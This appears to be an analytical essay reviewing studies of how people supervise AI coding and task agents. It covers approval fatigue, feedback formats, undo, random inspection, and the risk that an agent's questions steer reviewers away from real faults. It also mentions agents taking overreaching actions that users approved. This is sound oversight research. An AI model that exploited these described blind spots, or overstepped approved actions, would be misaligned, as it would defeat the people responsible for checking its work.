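Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from real sessions to compare how new and experienced users oversee Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

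Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the two figures aren't independent. People who turn approval off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt.

The figures also don't show that individuals changed their habits. Suppose a fifth of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If everyone in the first group keeps using the tool but about 62% of the second group leave before their 750th session, automatic approval will rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing. Following the same accounts over time would distinguish between these explanations.

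According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Most of the actions may have been harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan that provides better evidence. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving them one at a time, leaving the review to a model, or writing policies about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that took place.

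Writing principles once may not be less tiring than giving repeated approvals, because it is hard to anticipate what an agent might do before seeing it work. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end. Checking partway through gives people something concrete to judge while it is still easy to redirect the agent.

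Little of this evidence measures lasting differences between people. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent's work as it happened, and some reviewed it afterwards, but how closely they checked also depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that all 17 experienced developers it studied saw a need to constrain agents, but they differed in how and how much they did so. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, how much people wanted to automate varied substantially between areas of life. None of these studies establishes whether the same person would choose the same kind of oversight again for the same task.

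### What different kinds of feedback pick up

The obvious way to compare methods of correcting written answers would be to have the same people rate an answer, criticise it, rewrite it and state a general principle, then measure what a model learned from each. The available studies cover parts of this comparison.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how models revised their answers with and without a user's feedback. With feedback, a larger share of the improvements were to content, such as facts, completeness and logic, and a smaller share were to style. An automated judge that compared answers in pairs tended to favour style changes and missed the improvement in content. These results are a reason to value a critique over a verdict alone. However, another model classified the changes, and the study compared feedback with no feedback, not with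 a rating or a rewritten answer.

Feedback formats can also draw attention to different faults. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares several sources of feedback for revising websites, including people's written comments and critiques inferred from watching people use the sites. Of the critiques inferred from use, 26% concerned search and its results. The written comments focused on filters and sorting (25%) and on the shopping cart and checkout (20%). Revisions based on observed use also added much more code.

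People may struggle with a search box without thinking to mention it afterwards. Whatever the reason, a designer who collected only written comments would find different problems from one who watched people use the site. So no format is best in general, because each may be better at revealing certain faults.

### Design choices that follow from the evidence

The recommendations below are inferences from these results, and most still need testing with agents.

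An agent should show what it is unsure about together with what it currently plans to do. The accountant would see the question about refunds next to last month's total as the program now calculates it, with the refunded invoices marked. This should suit people who like explanations as well as those who like rollouts. But it may save time without helping people catch more errors. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

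An interface should offer a default way to correct the system and an easy alternative. A sensible default is for the system to ask before doing any work that depends on an unresolved choice with serious consequences. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) builds this rule into its design. The accountant could answer the question, or open the draft with one click and edit it. People's preferences change with the task, so the system shouldn't assume that someone who edited yesterday wants to edit today. A single alternative is also easier to learn than the six extra tools in the minigolf study.

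Interfaces should store each correction with its format and what the agent had displayed beforehand. The same correction can mean different things depending on what the person was correcting, as the example of the cup and the laptop showed. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, so a system that treated every one as disapproval would often be wrong. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the person already had enough help to continue alone.

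Even an edit may not express a preference. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people debugged a team of agents by editing the messages between them, making 24 edits across eight sessions. They made instructions more specific, simplified them or changed the plan, often to find out what would have happened otherwise. An algorithm that learned from those edits could mistake an experiment for a preference. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that systems avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences and let people reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach. A short optional label, such as "just testing" or "always do this", might be enough to show what the person meant.

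Designers should judge a correction format by what the system does afterwards as well as by how much people like it. For an agent that keeps what it learns, they could collect corrections on one set of tasks and measure performance on similar tasks that nobody has corrected. In the accountant's case, that would mean checking next month's total as well as the one she has just fixed. An automated judge may be unreliable for this, because the one in the study of user feedback was biased towards style. The test should also include tasks the agent already does well, because a format that encourages unnecessary edits can worsen its performance on them.

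Interfaces should make actions easy to undo. Of the 254 comments in *Plan-Then-Execute*, 163 came after the action had run, when people could see its result. Correcting an action at that point is reasonable only if they can reverse it. Reliable undo might also make people more willing to try a correction than the minigolf players were to reload a saved swing.

Undo also reduces how often an agent needs to ask for permission. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken through its service for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent could ask for approval before these actions and let people reverse the rest. But 0.8% of the roughly one million actions in the sample is still about 8,000, and a Claude model classified the actions without seeing everything that happened afterward.

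### When a question hides a fault

Participants in the coffee study varied more on features that an explanation hadn't named. This narrowing of attention is more serious in oversight, because a system that chooses what to ask also influences what the person examines. If the agent asks about refunds, the accountant may check the refunds carefully and miss that the agent counted one week twice.

The coffee study couldn't measure this risk because its explanations were always correct, but some invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose a reviewer who receives no question finds any given fault half the time. A question about that fault raises her chance to 90%, while a question about something else lowers it to 25%. Asking then helps overall if the question names the real fault more than about 38% of the time. An agent that names it 70% of the time would raise the share of faults found from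 50% to about 71%. But the reviewer would find only 25% of the faults the agent didn't ask about, down from 50%.

An agent that asks questions only when it is uncertain won't ask about mistakes it makes confidently. The reviewer would then pay the least attention where the agent is wrong but confident, which is where she is most needed. An incomplete question can misdirect her attention as easily as a wrong one, and she may feel reassured because she has checked something.

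People don't reliably choose the right things to check, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 cases in which a person supervised an agent whose work contained a defect that produced no visible error. In the first of two rounds, people did some additional checking in 91.7% of cases. But across both rounds, they considered the risks related to the task's requirements in only 40 of the 71 cases. They produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26.

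The biggest loss came from checking the wrong things, before people had any evidence to interpret. In the second round they did better without checking more often, apparently because they chose better things to check. An agent could help reviewers make that choice by asking good questions, though a bad question could send even a careful reviewer in the wrong direction.

An interface could combine the agent's questions with inspections that the agent doesn't guide. The person should probably inspect the work before she sees the question, since she can't easily forget it afterwards. The interface should choose which work she inspects at random or by a fixed rule, so that the agent's confidence doesn't affect the choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* includes such a rule, which triggers a review of results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, even if nothing appears to have gone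 wrong. The agent does the review itself in that design, but the same trigger could call a person instead.

Inspection takes time. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to answer a question and ten to inspect a job fully. Inspecting a random tenth of the agent's jobs adds an average of one minute per job, which doubles her work. If each inspection has a 50% chance of catching a fault that occurs in every job, she has a 5% chance of finding it on any given job, a 64% chance within 20 jobs and a 90% chance within 45.

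Random inspection with a 95% chance of missing any one mistake may be good enough for an error in a report that the agent can reissue, but not for a single payment to the wrong account. It suits faults that recur and can be undone, while irreversible actions need an inspection every time. If the agent takes more irreversible actions than people can inspect properly, asking them a better-worded question won't solve the problem.

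### One format or several?

There is a good case for giving everyone the same format. An organisation can train its reviewers once and help them more easily when they get stuck. If they all answer the same questions about the same kinds of action, a manager can compare their records and notice if one reviewer approves everything. After an accident, an investigator can establish what the reviewer saw and approved. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that money transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders should each have an explicitly assigned kind of oversight, though not necessarily the same kind.

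Letting reviewers choose how they correct a system makes their records harder to compare. If one reviewer writes comments and another edits drafts, a difference in the faults they report may come from the format instead of their judgement. Yan's experiment is also a reason not to assume that people supervise best when they set their own rules.

If everyone uses the same correction format, they will all tend to miss the same things. In the website study, relying on written comments alone would have shifted attention away from search. Some people can't use the standard format at all, like the man in the kitchen study whose equipment couldn't hold down a button, or an accountant who has to approve code she can't read. These are stronger reasons to offer a choice of formats than people's preferences, since there is little evidence that those preferences last.

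The two cases apply to different parts of the interface. Approving a consequential action should follow a standard procedure, so everyone who authorises a payment sees the same confirmation screen with the amount and the recipient. Correcting the agent's work can be more flexible. The accountant could answer the question about refunds, edit the draft or supply three worked invoices. In each case, the system could keep the same basic record, including what the agent proposed, what she changed and how she changed it.

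Someone would still have to interpret records that contain sentences, edits and examples, which takes more work than counting ticked boxes. For a small team whose reviewers each make only a few corrections a month, the extra work may outweigh the benefit. In that case, one well-tested format, with exceptions for people who can't use it, would be better. A service with thousands of regular users has more reason to offer alternatives, and enough corrections to find out whether they help.
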